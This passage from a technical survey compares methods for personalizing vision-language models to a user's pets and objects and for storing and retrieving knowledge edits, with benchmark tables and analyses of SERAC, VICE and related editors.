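The limits also vary between editors. After 100 edits, ROME's accuracy on mathematical problems was close to zero, while AlphaEdit's had barely changed. Zhou and colleagues found that fine-tuning on full statements of the new facts reached 72% on questions that required combining several facts, compared with 42% for ROME. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) confirms that most existing editors struggle by 6,000 edits, but still looks for a more stable way to change the weights. Ren and colleagues call their theory a falsifiable hypothesis and do not reject parameter editing altogether.

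## Experiments on personal objects and user facts

Suppose a user shows a model some photographs and says, "This is my dog Bo, who is afraid of stairs." The model has to recognise Bo in new pictures and remember that he is afraid of stairs, which the pictures don't show. Research on personalization, which adapts a model to one user's pets, possessions and friends, has mostly dealt with recognition. As in knowledge editing, researchers can either train the new knowledge into the model or store it and look it up when it is relevant to a picture. The earliest methods required new training for every object. Later ones trained a model once to use whatever references a user supplies, and several recent ones need no training.

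### Training for every object

Alaluf, Richardson and colleagues explain in *MyVLM* (2024) why they did not simply use a knowledge editor. An edit changes the answer to a particular question, whereas a personalized model has to recognise Bo in new settings, separate Bo from the background, and mention Bo naturally in a longer answer.

Their method leaves the vision-language model frozen and trains two small parts for each object. The first is a concept head, a classifier that decides whether the object is in the picture. It does for pictures roughly what SERAC's scope classifier does for text. For objects, it works on features from CLIP, a widely used image encoder, and for people an existing face-recognition network takes its place. The second part is a concept embedding, a single vector that joins the image features whenever the head detects the object. Training finds the vector

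$$e^* = \arg\min_e \sum_{i=1}^{N} L_{\text{CE}}\bigl(t_i,\, o(I_i, e)\bigr),$$

where $I_i$ is a training photograph, $t_i$ is a caption for it that includes the object's name, and $o(I_i, e)$ is the caption the model writes with the vector $e$ added. The loss $L_{\text{CE}}$ is small when the two captions agree. At first, the new vector drew so much attention that the model neglected the rest of the picture, so the final version also penalizes attention to it.

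Alaluf and colleagues tested MyVLM on 29 objects and 16 people, with four training photographs of each. The right name appeared in 87% of captions of new photographs with BLIP-2 and 96% with LLaVA. As a baseline, they had a language model insert the name wherever an ordinary caption contained a suitable keyword, which scored 54% and 46%. They also showed MyVLM answering questions, but reported only examples.

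*Yo'LLaVA* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) dropped the separate classifier. Its method learns 16 vectors that take the place of a description of the object in the prompt, along with an embedding and output weights for the object's name. It combines the two families of editor, because gradient descent produces the vectors but the system stores them and supplies them in the prompt, and almost all the original weights stay fixed.

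Five photographs of the object are enough, but training also needs about 200 pictures of other things. Roughly half of these are look-alikes, such as other yellow stuffed animals if the object is one. Adding the look-alikes raised recognition accuracy from 75% to 91% in one comparison. Nguyen and colleagues left out the object's photograph when training the model on questions about its appearance, because the model could otherwise have taken the answer from the photograph without storing anything in the vectors.

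The experiments covered 40 people, pets, landmarks, objects and fictional characters. The recognition columns below show accuracy on pictures with and without the subject, and the last column covers 400 two-choice questions about the subjects' appearance, asked without a picture.

| Method | Prompt tokens per object | Object present | Object absent | Average | Questions without a picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
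| LLaVA, no information | 0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 50.0 | 65.9 |
| LLaVA, human description | about 16 | 74.0 | 90.3 | 82.2 | 79.0 |
| Yo'LLaVA | 16 | 94.9 | 89.8 | 92.4 | 88.3 |
| GPT-4V, human description | about 16 | 69.6 | 98.5 | 84.1 | 79.8 |
| GPT-4V, one photograph | about 1,000 | 80.9 | 99.2 | 90.1 | 98.2 |
| GPT-4V, five photographs | about 5,000 | 85.1 | 99.8 | 92.5 | 98.7 |

Yo'LLaVA's average score matches that of GPT-4V with five photographs, but it raises far more false alarms. The test had 333 cases with the object present and 13,320 with it absent. Yo'LLaVA correctly detected the object 316 times, but its 10.2% error rate on the absent cases produced about 1,360 false alarms. Its reports that the object was present were therefore right only about 19% of the time, compared with 91% for GPT-4V with five photographs. GPT-4V is a different and more capable model, so this comparison doesn't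 isolate the effect of training, but an assistant that repeatedly mistakes other dogs for Bo would be hard to use.

A further 171 questions came with a photograph of the object. Plain LLaVA scored 90% on these with no prior information about the object, and Yo'LLaVA scored 93%. If the photograph shows only one dog, a model can answer where Bo is with almost no information about Bo.

### Training once and supplying references later

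Putting photographs and names in the prompt avoids the inconvenience of training a model for every new pet or friend, but *Personalized Visual Instruction Tuning* (Pi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that the models of the time struggled with such prompts. When asked about a particular person, they tended to give a general answer or describe someone else. The paper's method, PVIT, trains the model to use these prompts. Each person appears as a photograph followed by an introduction, with special markers around the pair so that the model doesn't attach a name to the wrong face.

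No suitable training data existed, so Pi and colleagues generated some. Their software found people in ordinary photographs, produced new pictures of the same faces, and had a language model write questions about them. The software drew names at random from a list of about 600, so the model being trained had to take each name from the prompt instead of memorizing it. Some questions asked about a person who wasn't in the picture, because models often picked out somebody else.

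*RAP* (2024) adds a database of the user's objects. For each new picture, a retriever finds the stored objects most likely to be in it and puts their information in the prompt. Once the model has been trained to use this information, the user can add or change entries without further training.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize Your Large Vision-language Models with In-context Prompt Tuning*, keep the vision-language model frozen and train only a small network, the projector, on 350 people, animals, objects and scenes. The projector turns photographs of a new object into at most 20 vectors for the prompt. These vectors are similar to Yo'LLaVA's learned tokens, but a new object requires no further training. When the projector is trained, one penalty discourages the vectors from encoding the background, and another keeps the vectors of different objects from becoming too similar.

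Their test had 200 new concepts with one to six photographs each, and 300 query pictures showing up to six concepts at once. The scores below combine questions about one concept with questions about several. The score for open questions measures word overlap with a reference answer. The captioning score averages how often the right names appear and how close the caption's meaning is to that of a reference.

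| Model | Method | Recognition | Multiple choice | Open questions | Captioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | Photographs in the prompt | 60.8 | 63.0 | 50.4 | 18.8 |
| | Yo'LLaVA | 68.6 | 61.5 | 48.5 | 42.5 |
| | PVIT | 71.2 | 65.8 | 56.2 | 51.9 |
| | RAP | 69.0 | 64.5 | 55.8 | 52.2 |
| | In-context prompt tuning | 86.8 | 79.1 | 70.2 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Photographs in the prompt | 76.4 | 83.5 | 67.0 | 59.3 |
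| | In-context prompt tuning | 95.0 | 87.9 | 73.6 | 82.6 |

Plain photographs in the prompt work much better with the newer model. The trained projector's advantage shrinks from 16 points to 4 on multiple-choice questions, though it remains large for recognition and captioning. Some of the advantage may come from the test, since Li and colleagues built it themselves and the projector's training included three of its four question types.

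The method's lead is smaller on public benchmarks. On Yo'LLaVA's benchmark, it scored 92.6, while MC-LLaVA, an extension of Yo'LLaVA that still requires training for each object, scored 92.1. *MMPB* (2025) presents each concept as either reference images or a text description. The scores there were 85.3 and 82.4, while ordinary prompting reached 58.9.

### Retrieval without training

R2P, a method from 2025, requires no training. According to *ReCoG* (Yu and Kweon, 2026), it stores one photograph of each object with its CLIP features and a description written by the vision-language model. For a new picture, it uses the CLIP features to find the few closest objects. It then prompts the model with "Is this the object in the picture?" for each one and chooses the object with the most confident yes.

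Seifi, Gardier and colleagues (2026), in *Ego*, store some of the photograph's visual tokens, the vectors that represent it inside the model, each covering a small patch. Ego first asks the model for keywords describing the object, then measures how strongly those keywords attend to each patch. The importance of patch $j$ is the average

$$I_j = \frac{1}{|L|\,H\,N_w}\sum_{l \in L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{n=1}^{N_w} A^{l,h}_{n,j},$$

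where $A^{l,h}_{n,j}$ is the attention from keyword token $n$ to patch $j$ in layer $l$ and attention head $h$. The average runs over a chosen set of layers $L$, all $H$ heads and all $N_w$ keyword tokens. Ego keeps the most important patches, up to a fifth of the total, and puts their tokens in later prompts next to the object's name.

Earlier papers used different models and scoring rules, so Seifi and colleagues reran the main methods with the same model, InternVL3-14B, and one photograph per object. They scored recognition by F1, which combines the share of objects found with the share of detections that are correct, so false alarms lower the score. The last two columns show accuracy on questions and how often captions included the right name.

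| Method | Recognition, 29 objects (MyVLM) | Recognition, 40 concepts (Yo'LLaVA) | Recognition, 14 concepts (This-is-my) | Questions (Yo'LLaVA) | Captions (MyVLM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAP | 77.0 | 63.3 | 87.1 | 97.6 | 65.6 |
| R2P | 68.5 | 65.5 | 67.7 | 94.0 | 77.5 |
| Ego | 90.2 | 80.2 | 79.1 | 92.3 | 91.3 |

RAP found 94% of the Yo'LLaVA concepts, but fewer than half of its detections were correct. Seifi and colleagues attribute the false detections to its fine-tuning. It did best on question answering, where the question names the object and RAP's training included similar examples. One-off training therefore helps with some tasks, but a recent model without it recognises objects better on two of the three datasets.

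Ego's experiments also compare storing an object's appearance as words with storing it as pictures. On the Yo'LLaVA concepts, keywords alone gave an F1 of 71.3, while all the visual tokens from the photograph gave 84.1. Using both gave 82.5, so adding the keywords to the visual tokens didn't help. GPT-4V also recognised objects better from photographs than from descriptions. Text in the prompt did well on gestures and user facts in Du and colleagues' tests, but it is a poor substitute for a picture for identifying a particular object.

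Retrieval also seems to work better with large collections. Yu and Kweon report how often each method recognises an object that is present. On the 29 MyVLM objects, every method scores between 94% and 99%. On PerVA, which has 329 concepts, MyVLM falls to 66% and Yo'LLaVA to 75%, while the retrieval methods RAP and R2P score 93% and 90%.

### Objects that look almost alike

An accurate stored description may still be useless for telling two objects apart. "A black bird with a pointed bill" could describe a grackle, a crow or a blackbird. Yu and Kweon tested this with 20 bird species, most of them black, storing one photograph of each and using 19 others as queries. R2P identified 63.8% of the birds, compared with 87.9% when the 20 species were chosen at random.

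The paper's own method, ReCoG, stores differences between objects. To build the database, it shows the model two objects at a time and prompts it to describe how they differ. For a new picture, ReCoG uses CLIP features to narrow the choice to a few candidates. The model then compares the candidates in pairs, with the stored differences in its prompt, and the candidate that wins the most comparisons is the answer. ReCoG identified 86.3% of the mostly black birds.

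ReCoG changes both the stored text and the way of choosing, so Yu and Kweon also tested each change separately:

| Stored text | Candidates judged one at a time | Candidates compared in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A separate description of each species | 63.8 (R2P) | 41.8 |
| Differences between species | 74.0 | 86.3 (ReCoG) |

Comparing pairs made the result much worse when the stored text was a set of separate descriptions, so the improvement depends on storing the right information. R2P also gives the model the stored photograph, but this evidently did not make up for the uninformative text.

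The birds are labelled by species rather than as individual pets, so two photographs with the same label usually show different animals. A second test comes closer to telling near-identical objects apart. It uses 20 computer-generated scenes of simple shapes, and the system must recognise each scene from a new viewpoint. Some scenes differ only in the colour or material of one shape. R2P scored 61.1% and ReCoG 87.2%.

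The number of differences to store grows quickly with the collection, because every pair needs one and 20 objects already make 190 pairs. Comparing each object only with its two nearest neighbours reduced this to 26 pairs and still gave 85.0%. With all 200 bird species in the dataset, a version that used just the nearest neighbour scored only 56.2%, though this was higher than R2P's 48.6%.

### Recognising Bo and remembering the stairs

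None of these experiments tests whether the model remembers a fact that isn't visible in an image, such as Bo's fear of stairs. MyVLM's main test checks whether a caption contains a name. Yo'LLaVA's questions are about visible features, and Nguyen and colleagues mention linking a dog to its medical records or preferences only as future work. The introductions in PVIT's training data contain only names, and hobbies and professions are also left for future work. In-context prompt tuning defines a concept as a label with photographs, so its projector never receives a fact that the photographs don't show.

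High personalization scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a model handles free-text facts. Du and colleagues' user-specific edits do test such facts, but IKE, the method that did best on them, always had the right entry in its prompt. A real assistant has to identify Bo first. If it recognises Bo in 90% of photographs and uses the stored fact correctly in 90% of those cases, it will answer correctly about 81% of the time.

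The two tasks may need different kinds of storage. A database entry can hold a photograph for recognition and a sentence about the stairs, and changing the sentence doesn't affect the photograph. Learned tokens could hold both, but Yo'LLaVA's training questions cover only appearance, and adding a new fact would require retraining the tokens.

### The case for storing user facts in weights

The best argument for changing weights comes from text-only research. The usual way to train a user's facts into a model is to give each user a separate LoRA adapter, which changes calculations throughout the model, even for text unrelated to the user. *User as Engram* (Bojie Li, 2026) proposes writing each fact to a specific address instead.

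This requires a model with an Engram memory, a large table that the model learns during its original training. At each position in a text, a fixed formula converts the last few tokens into row numbers. The model retrieves those rows, combines them into a vector $e_t$, and adds

$$\alpha_t W_V e_t$$

to its calculation. Here $W_V$ is a learned matrix and $\alpha_t$ is a gate between 0 and 1 that controls how much the rows contribute. To store the name of a user's cardiologist, the system finds the roughly 16 rows that the words "my cardiologist is" lead to. It then adjusts the values in those rows until the model continues with the right name. A server can insert one user's rows before answering and restore the originals afterwards, so one user's facts never reach another.

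Li compared the two methods on 20 invented users with 34 facts each, using a model with 1.2 billion parameters. The LoRA adapters more than tripled the model's loss on unrelated text, while the Engram rows left it essentially unchanged. With either method, the model could recall facts that a question asked for directly. It did worse on indirect questions, such as where a user visiting California should go for a heart check-up, which requires knowing who the user's cardiologist is. The model answered 6% of the indirect questions with the LoRA adapters and 23% with Engram rows alone.

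The best parametric result, 44%, came from combining each user's rows with a LoRA adapter shared by all users. Li trained this adapter on ten other people's data to teach the model how to reason from personal facts. The shared adapter raises the loss on unrelated text, but by much less than the individual adapters do. The harm that individual adapters did to reasoning depended on the base model. On four larger models trained to follow instructions, individual adapters improved the average score on indirect questions, and at most a fifth of users did worse than without an adapter.

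Retrieval still performed well in the same study. When Li retrieved three facts for the prompt and used the shared adapter, the model answered 54% of indirect questions correctly. The score fell to 47% when the retriever searched 1,000 facts, while the Engram system stayed at 44%. However, the extra facts belonged to other users, so the Engram table still held only the asker's 34 facts, and an ordinary database could also restrict its search to one user. When Li put 1,000 facts in a single user's table, the right answer was the model's first choice only 35% of the time.

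The rows' addresses depend on exact wording. When a question repeated the stored words, retrieval was nearly perfect and Engram got 68% right. On reworded questions, retrieval scored between 60% and 75% and Engram reached 97%, but only after the system had stored each fact under every rewording it expected. Engram also rarely combined facts correctly, such as using "my doctor is Patel" and "Patel works at Globex" to answer where the doctor works. It succeeded in only 13% of the cases that actually required combining facts.

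The dependence on wording is a more basic obstacle for pictures, because a photograph of Bo contains no words that lead to Bo's rows. Another component would have to recognise the dog and supply the name. Li's results show that facts can be stored in weights without disturbing unrelated text, but nobody has yet shown that this works better than a database for a user's photographs.

### Inspecting and deleting what an assistant knows

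Deployed assistants mostly keep user facts outside the weights. Li describes two common arrangements. In one, the system extracts facts from conversations into a text file, which it includes in the prompt. In the other, it searches a database of facts for each question. Both store ordinary sentences, so an assistant can show users what it has stored and let them correct or delete a single entry. However, an assistant that can still search the original conversation might find a deleted fact again.

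The trained alternatives are harder to inspect. A user can delete all of Bo's learned tokens, but can't read them or remove one detail. Removing a personal LoRA adapter erases everything in it, and removing a single fact would normally mean retraining the adapter. Single facts are easier to remove from Engram rows, because the system tracks which rows belong to which fact and can restore the originals. But for users with many facts, Li adjusts all the rows together so that they don't interfere, and the remaining facts may work less well once some of those rows are restored.

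## Experiments on retrieving the right edit and rejecting the wrong one

An assistant that stores its edits outside the model has to choose one edit, or none, for each question. Most memory-based editors find the stored edit that best matches the question, then apply it only if the match is good enough.

An editor that retrieves edits from memory can fail in three ways. Suppose the memory holds an edited offside rule and an edited handball rule. When a user shows the edited offside signal, the editor may pick the handball rule, which is a retrieval error. It may also pick the offside rule but reject the match as too weak, so that the unedited model answers, which is a false rejection. When a user asks about a corner kick, which no edit covers, the editor may apply the offside rule, which is a false acceptance.

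Retrieval errors and false rejections lower reliability, while false acceptances lower locality. Single-edit tests cannot produce retrieval errors, because the memory contains only one edit.

### Opposite results for SERAC

In the single-edit tests by Du and colleagues, SERAC left unrelated answers alone but made hardly any edits. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) found the reverse in *Lifelong Knowledge Editing for Vision Language Models with Low-Rank Mixture-of-Experts*. The scores below are for one edit at a time on LLaVA-1.5. E-VQA and E-IC, two datasets from Cheng and colleagues, contain edits that correct answers to visual questions and image captions, respectively.

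| Test | Edits | Reliability with the picture | Text locality | Image locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Visual entity | 35.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 |
| | Visual semantic | 30.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| | User-specific | 36.3 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Chen and colleagues | E-VQA | 89.3 | 82.1 | 23.8 |
| | E-IC | 88.2 | 84.0 | 28.6 |
| | VLKEB | 89.8 | 66.7 | 14.2 |

In Chen and colleagues' tests, image locality was already low with a single edit in memory, so a crowded memory can't be the main cause. After 1,000 edits on E-VQA, image locality was 15.7% for LLaVA-1.5 and 13.4% for MiniGPT-4. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reprints these SERAC results as a baseline for its editor, VICE.

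A possible explanation is that SERAC's text-based classifier rejects nearly every question in one setup and accepts far too many in the other. The locality scores provide a way to check this. When the classifier rejects an unrelated question, the base model answers it exactly as before, and the question scores 100%. Let $p$ be the share of unrelated questions that the classifier accepts, and $a$ the average agreement with the old answers on those questions. Locality is then

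$$L = (1 - p) + p\,a \;\ge\; 1 - p.$$

An image locality of 23.8% on E-VQA therefore means that the classifier accepted at least 76.2% of the unrelated picture questions. The minimum for VLKEB is 85.8%. The true shares are probably higher, since the counterfactual model will sometimes give the same answer as the base model by chance.

In Du and colleagues' tests, SERAC's classifier seems to have rejected most related questions. The evidence is strongest for text questions, where SERAC scored almost exactly the same as the unedited model. They report no unedited score for picture questions, but SERAC scored far below MEND and IKE on visual semantic knowledge, so the classifier probably rejected most related picture questions too.

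The wording of the edits may explain part of the conflict, because VLKEB's unrelated picture questions are more like its own edits than like a question about where play restarts. The source of the unrelated questions doesn't explain it, because Du and colleagues also took their image locality questions from VLKEB.

However, SERAC behaved in both ways on Du and colleagues' own visual semantic edits. Their repeated-edit test makes further edits and then returns to the original one:

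| Test on LLaVA-1.5 | Text reliability | Image reliability | Image locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-edit test | 29.0 | 30.0 | 100.0 |
| Repeated-edit test, before further edits | 27.8 | 41.1 | 34.5 |
| Repeated-edit test, after three further edits | 28.0 | 29.7 | 13.6 |

In the middle row, SERAC's text reliability is the same as the unedited model's, so the classifier was still rejecting text questions about the edit. But it accepted at least 65% of the unrelated picture questions. The same system can therefore reject too many questions of one kind and accept too many of another.

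Three more edits lowered image reliability by 11 points. Retrieval errors would explain this, because a text-based classifier can't tell apart several edits whose questions are all about "the gesture in the image".

These rows need some caution because SERAC's starting row in the matching table for BLIP-2 looks like a misplaced LLaVA-1.5 result. That row lists a text reliability of 29.0, but BLIP-2 scored 18.3 both in the single-edit test and after further edits.

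*Visual-Oriented Fine-Grained Knowledge Editing for MultiModal Large Language Models* tests SERAC's classifier directly. The classifier was accurate on text questions, but it judged most picture questions to be within the scope of the edit, whether or not they were. Both the related and unrelated questions in that test closely resembled the text of the edit.

The explanation therefore holds up fairly well, but a poor classifier is only part of the reason for SERAC's low image locality. Chen and colleagues also tested LTE and RECIPE, two editors from text-only research that retrieve stored edits. With one edit on LLaVA-1.5, both editors kept 80% to 89% image locality on E-VQA and VLKEB. They put the retrieved edit in front of the question and let the full model answer, so an irrelevant edit may not change the answer. Chen and colleagues' version of SERAC instead sends the questions its classifier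 accepts to OPT-125M, which is unlikely to reproduce the base model's answer.

It is still unclear why the classifier behaved so differently in the two sets of tests. Chen and colleagues had 6,345 training edits for E-VQA and 5,000 for VLKEB, and trained for up to 200,000 iterations. Du and colleagues had 214 visual semantic edits and trained for 20,000 iterations, with a learning rate ten times lower on LLaVA-1.5. Neither group varied these settings one at a time.

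### Matching pictures as well as words

*Visual-Oriented Fine-Grained Knowledge Editing* proposes MSCKE, an editor that keeps SERAC's overall design but gives the classifier access to the image. Its memory stores the image with each edit, and the classifier's training examples include images too. The classifier uses CLIP, which can encode both images and text. For the stored edit and for the new question, an attention step picks out the parts of the image that are relevant to the text and combines them into one vector. As in SERAC, the counterfactual model answers if the match scores at least 0.5.

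The paper's benchmark, FGVEdit, uses photographs that show several things. Each photograph has several questions, one of which becomes the edit. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged which of the other questions would need a different answer after the edit. For example, if an edit changes what is flying over a beach from a bird to a kite, a question about who is holding its string is related, but one about the colour of the sand is not. The specificity score averages the share of related questions that the edited model answers correctly and the share of unrelated questions whose answers stay the same.

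| Editor | BLIP-2 | MiniGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| IKE | 20.1 | 25.3 |
| SERAC | 31.9 | 37.9 |
| MSCKE | 61.6 | 57.2 |
| MEND | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| MSCKE with MEND | 68.4 | 72.0 |

An editor that does nothing would keep every unrelated answer and so score at least 50. SERAC and IKE scored below that. MSCKE scored much higher than SERAC, but only 12 points above 50 on BLIP-2 and 7 on MiniGPT-4.

Without a scope classifier, MEND scored higher than MSCKE. When MEND is combined with the classifier, the edited model answers the questions that the classifier accepts, and the original model answers the rest. This added 2.5 points to MEND's score on BLIP-2 and 4.6 on MiniGPT-4. The classifier evidently helps, but most of its large advantage over SERAC disappears when the editor is already good at leaving unrelated answers unchanged.

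The specificity test uses the same photograph for the edit and the questions, so the classifier has to identify which part of the picture a question is about. For gestures, it would also have to distinguish between pictures.

Chen and colleagues' editor, LiveEdit, compares pictures and text in separate steps. For each edit, it stores a small set of weights, called an expert, that can alter the model's hidden vectors. Given a new picture and question, it discards the experts whose pictures don't match, then weights the rest by how well their questions match. Removing the text-based weighting lowered image locality on BLIP-2 from 97.4% to 75.7%. Image locality also fell, to 84.8%, when LiveEdit compared whole pictures instead of the features relevant to the question. Overall visual similarity is therefore not enough for choosing which edits to apply, even with ordinary visual questions.

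### How VICE stores and selects an edit

VICE, published in October 2026, adds pictures, a memory and a retrieval step to IKE. Each entry in its memory contains a picture, a question, the new answer, a written summary of the picture and a set of demonstrations.

Before the edit, a vision-language model (LLaVA-1.5 in the experiments) writes the summary. It has three parts: the visual evidence relevant to the question, other things in the picture that could distract from it, and a brief contrast between them. The model is instructed not to answer the question. For the offside edit, a good summary would describe an assistant referee holding a flag level above the head with both hands, and identify the players and the stadium as distractors.

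VICE puts such a summary at the start of every demonstration, before the new fact and the question. IKE's copy, update and retain demonstrations become five kinds:

| Kind | What the summary describes | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | The edited picture | The edited question | New |
| Text update | The edited picture | A rewording of the edited question | New |
| Image update | Another picture of the same thing | The edited question | New |
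| Text retain | The edited picture | An unrelated question without a picture | Original |
| Image retain | An unrelated picture | A question about that picture | Original |

As in IKE, the demonstrations come from other edits in a training set and contain no actual pictures.

To choose an edit, VICE encodes the user's picture $i$ and question $x$ with CLIP and joins the two vectors. A small two-layer network, the scope head, turns the result into a vector $z$ of length 1. Every edit $m$ in the memory has a vector $z_m$ that VICE computes in the same way. The best match has the score

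$$\rho = \max_m\, z^\top z_m.$$

VICE applies that edit if $\rho \ge 0.65$. Otherwise, the model receives the picture and question alone.

CLIP's own vectors sometimes place unrelated questions almost as close to an edit as related ones, so the scope head has to learn to separate them. Its training minimizes the sum of two terms:

$$L_{\text{ret}} = -\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{q \in R} \log \frac{\exp\bigl(z_q^\top a^*(q)/T\bigr)}{\sum_j \exp\bigl(z_q^\top a_j/T\bigr)}$$

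$$L_{\text{margin}} = \frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{q \in O} \max\Bigl(0,\; \max_j z_q^\top a_j - 0.5\Bigr)$$

Here $R$ is a set of related questions, which differ from the edit in wording or picture, and $O$ is a set of unrelated questions. The vectors $a_j$ represent the edits in the training batch, $a^*(q)$ is the right edit for question $q$, and the constant $T$ is 0.07.

The first term reduces retrieval errors by making each related question more similar to its own edit than to the others. The second reduces false acceptances. An unrelated question whose closest edit has a similarity of 0.8 adds 0.3 to the sum, while one at 0.4 adds nothing. Neither term directly requires the right edit to score above the 0.65 threshold, so an edit can be the best match by a wide margin and still fall below it.

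### What each part of VICE contributes

Wang and colleagues removed one part of VICE at a time in tests with LLaVA-1.5 on E-VQA. These are the results for single edits, where 1.00 is a perfect score:

| Version | Reliability | Reworded question | Different image | Text locality | Image locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full VICE | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Without the scope head | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
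| Without image summaries | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Without demonstrations | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The scope head mainly protects image locality. It matters more with a larger memory, because an unrelated picture is more likely to resemble at least one stored edit. After 1,000 edits, removing the scope head lowered image locality to 0.76, while full VICE stayed at 0.98.

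Removing the summaries had the largest effect on reworded questions, lowering the score by 42 points, compared with 17 points for a different image. If the summaries only drew attention to the right visual evidence, we would expect a larger drop when the image changes. They may also help the model use the rest of the prompt.

The score without demonstrations is surprisingly low, since GPT-J and the models in the driving tests rarely needed demonstrations to repeat a new answer from their prompt. The ablation doesn't include the unedited model, so it is hard to tell whether LLaVA-1.5 failed to use the new fact or removing the demonstrations also removed the fact.

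### Routing errors and the threshold

Most editing papers report only the final answers, which mix errors in choosing an edit with errors in using it. Wang and colleagues also report VICE's choices on E-VQA:

| Question | Right edit is the best match | Correct decision to apply or ignore | Type of wrong decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the edit | 100.0% | 100.0% | None |
| Reworded | 98.5% | 98.0% | False rejection, 2.0% |
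| Different image | 97.3% | 96.9% | False rejection, 3.1% |
| Unrelated, text only | – | 100.0% | None |
| Unrelated, with a picture | – | 94.3% | False acceptance, 5.7% |

For related questions, the second percentage counts any accepted edit as correct, even if it is the wrong one, so both columns are needed to work out how often the right edit was used. With a different image, retrieval fails 2.7% of the time and VICE rejects the best match 3.1% of the time. Between 94.2% and 96.9% of these questions therefore received the right edit, depending on how often both failures occurred on the same question.

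On questions with a different image, about 97% of VICE's answers were correct, so nearly all the loss of accuracy probably comes from choosing the edit. On reworded questions, VICE applied an edit 98% of the time, but only 88% of its answers were correct. Most of that loss must come after retrieval, when the model reads the prompt and answers.

The threshold trades false rejections against false acceptances. A low threshold applies edits more readily:

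| Threshold | Different image | Image locality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 98.4 | 75.0 |
| 0.65 | 96.9 | 97.2 |
| 0.85 | 65.3 | – |

Wang and colleagues don't report the exact image locality at a threshold of 0.85. Reliability on the original question and text locality hardly changed over this range. Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.65 lowers the score on new images by 1.5 points and raises image locality by 22 points, so 0.65 is the better choice on this dataset. Wang and colleagues also used 0.65 for their other datasets.

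The best threshold for a real assistant also depends on how often users ask about stored edits. Suppose an assistant receives 10,000 picture questions and only 100 concern an edit. At VICE's error rates, it would apply an edit to about 97 of those 100, but also to about 564 of the other 9,900. About 85% of the questions that received an edit shouldn't have. Some of the answers to these unrelated questions would stay the same, because the demonstrations teach the model to ignore irrelevant facts. In the threshold test, image locality was 97.2% even though VICE applied an edit to 5.7% of unrelated picture questions.

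### How much accuracy retrieval costs

*When Large Multimodal Models Confront Evolving Knowledge* (Jiang, Du and colleagues, 2025) makes it possible to estimate how much imperfect retrieval reduces performance. Its benchmark, MMEVOKE, has 9,422 pieces of knowledge about news and entities that appeared in 2024 or later. Each comes with a picture and a short text, and a question about it uses a different picture. The researchers chose two models from 2023, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL-Chat, which were unlikely to know the answers.

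They either fine-tuned the models on the new knowledge or retrieved texts for the prompt. The retriever compared the words of the question, the picture, or both. In a final condition, they supplied the right text directly. An answer counts as correct if it contains the reference answer. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5, in percent:

| Method | All | News | Entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new information | 4.9 | 7.4 | 2.2 |
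| Full fine-tuning | 18.0 | 21.4 | 14.4 |
| Retrieval by text | 24.1 | 37.3 | 9.5 |
| Retrieval by picture | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.8 |
| Retrieval by text and picture | 40.7 | 40.1 | 41.3 |
| Right text supplied | 56.1 | 56.8 | 55.4 |

Even with the best retriever, scores were 15 points lower than with the right text supplied, and with text-only retrieval they were 32 points lower. Qwen-VL-Chat showed a similar drop, scoring 32.8% with the best retriever and 49.0% with the right text.

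Retrieval still beat full fine-tuning overall, but the results for entities show that this depends on the retriever. With text-only retrieval, LLaVA-1.5 scored 9.5% on entities, below the 14.4% it scored after fine-tuning. A question such as "Which company produces the car in the image?" contains no name to search for. Questions about news contain more to search for, and text retrieval worked better than image retrieval on them.

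LLaVA-1.5 failed on 44% of questions even with the right text in its prompt. Strict scoring explains some of these failures, since the model's average word overlap with the reference answers was 76%. The model's age also matters, as the newer GPT-4.1 scored 75.0% with the right text. As models get better at using their prompts, retrieval errors will probably account for a larger share of the remaining mistakes.

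MMEVOKE has a matching text for every question, so it measures retrieval errors but not false acceptances. It also fine-tunes the models on the whole collection instead of making one edit at a time, so its fine-tuning scores are poor predictors of how FT-LLM or MEND would perform.

### Gestures that look alike

No published test measures retrieval for visual semantic knowledge in this way. The entity results are probably the closest guide, because the image questions by Du and colleagues don't name the gesture either. Retrieval has to find the right edit from the picture, so text-only retrieval would probably do badly.

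Gestures may also be harder to match by image than most entities. A car or a building usually fills much of the photograph and keeps the same shape. Two soccer signals may differ only in the angle of an arm, while the pitch, the kit and the crowd look the same. A retriever based on general visual similarity might match the referee or the stadium instead of the signal.

Adjusting the threshold would not fix this. Suppose a photograph of another referee making the edited signal has a similarity of 0.70 to the stored picture, and a photograph of the original referee signalling a corner kick has a similarity of 0.75. Any threshold low enough to apply the edit to the first photograph would also apply it to the second.

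A better option is to train the retriever on near misses, such as the same referee making two different signals. VICE's scope head could learn from such pairs, but its unrelated training questions come from ordinary locality tests, which rarely include them. The assistant could also store the unedited corner-kick rule as a separate entry. The corner-kick photograph would then have a closer match than the offside edit, and the system would no longer depend on the threshold to reject that edit.

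Written summaries might help if they record the right details. Wang and colleagues found recognisable words for the target in 95% of 500 summaries of bird photographs, but they were looking for general words such as "beak" and "wing". A similar check for gestures would accept a summary that mentions the referee's flag but not where it is pointing. In Yu and Kweon's test with black birds, describing the species separately was much less useful than describing how they differed, and the same is likely to be true of referee signals. VICE also uses its summaries only after choosing an edit, so even a perfect description of the signal would not help it find the right one.

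## Long edit sequences and measured running costs

An assistant in regular use receives one edit after another, and later edits can disturb earlier ones. To measure this, Du and colleagues made one edit, followed it with more edits, and then repeated the questions about the first. They tested FT-LLM, FT-Alignment and SERAC this way.

### Gestures after 80 further edits

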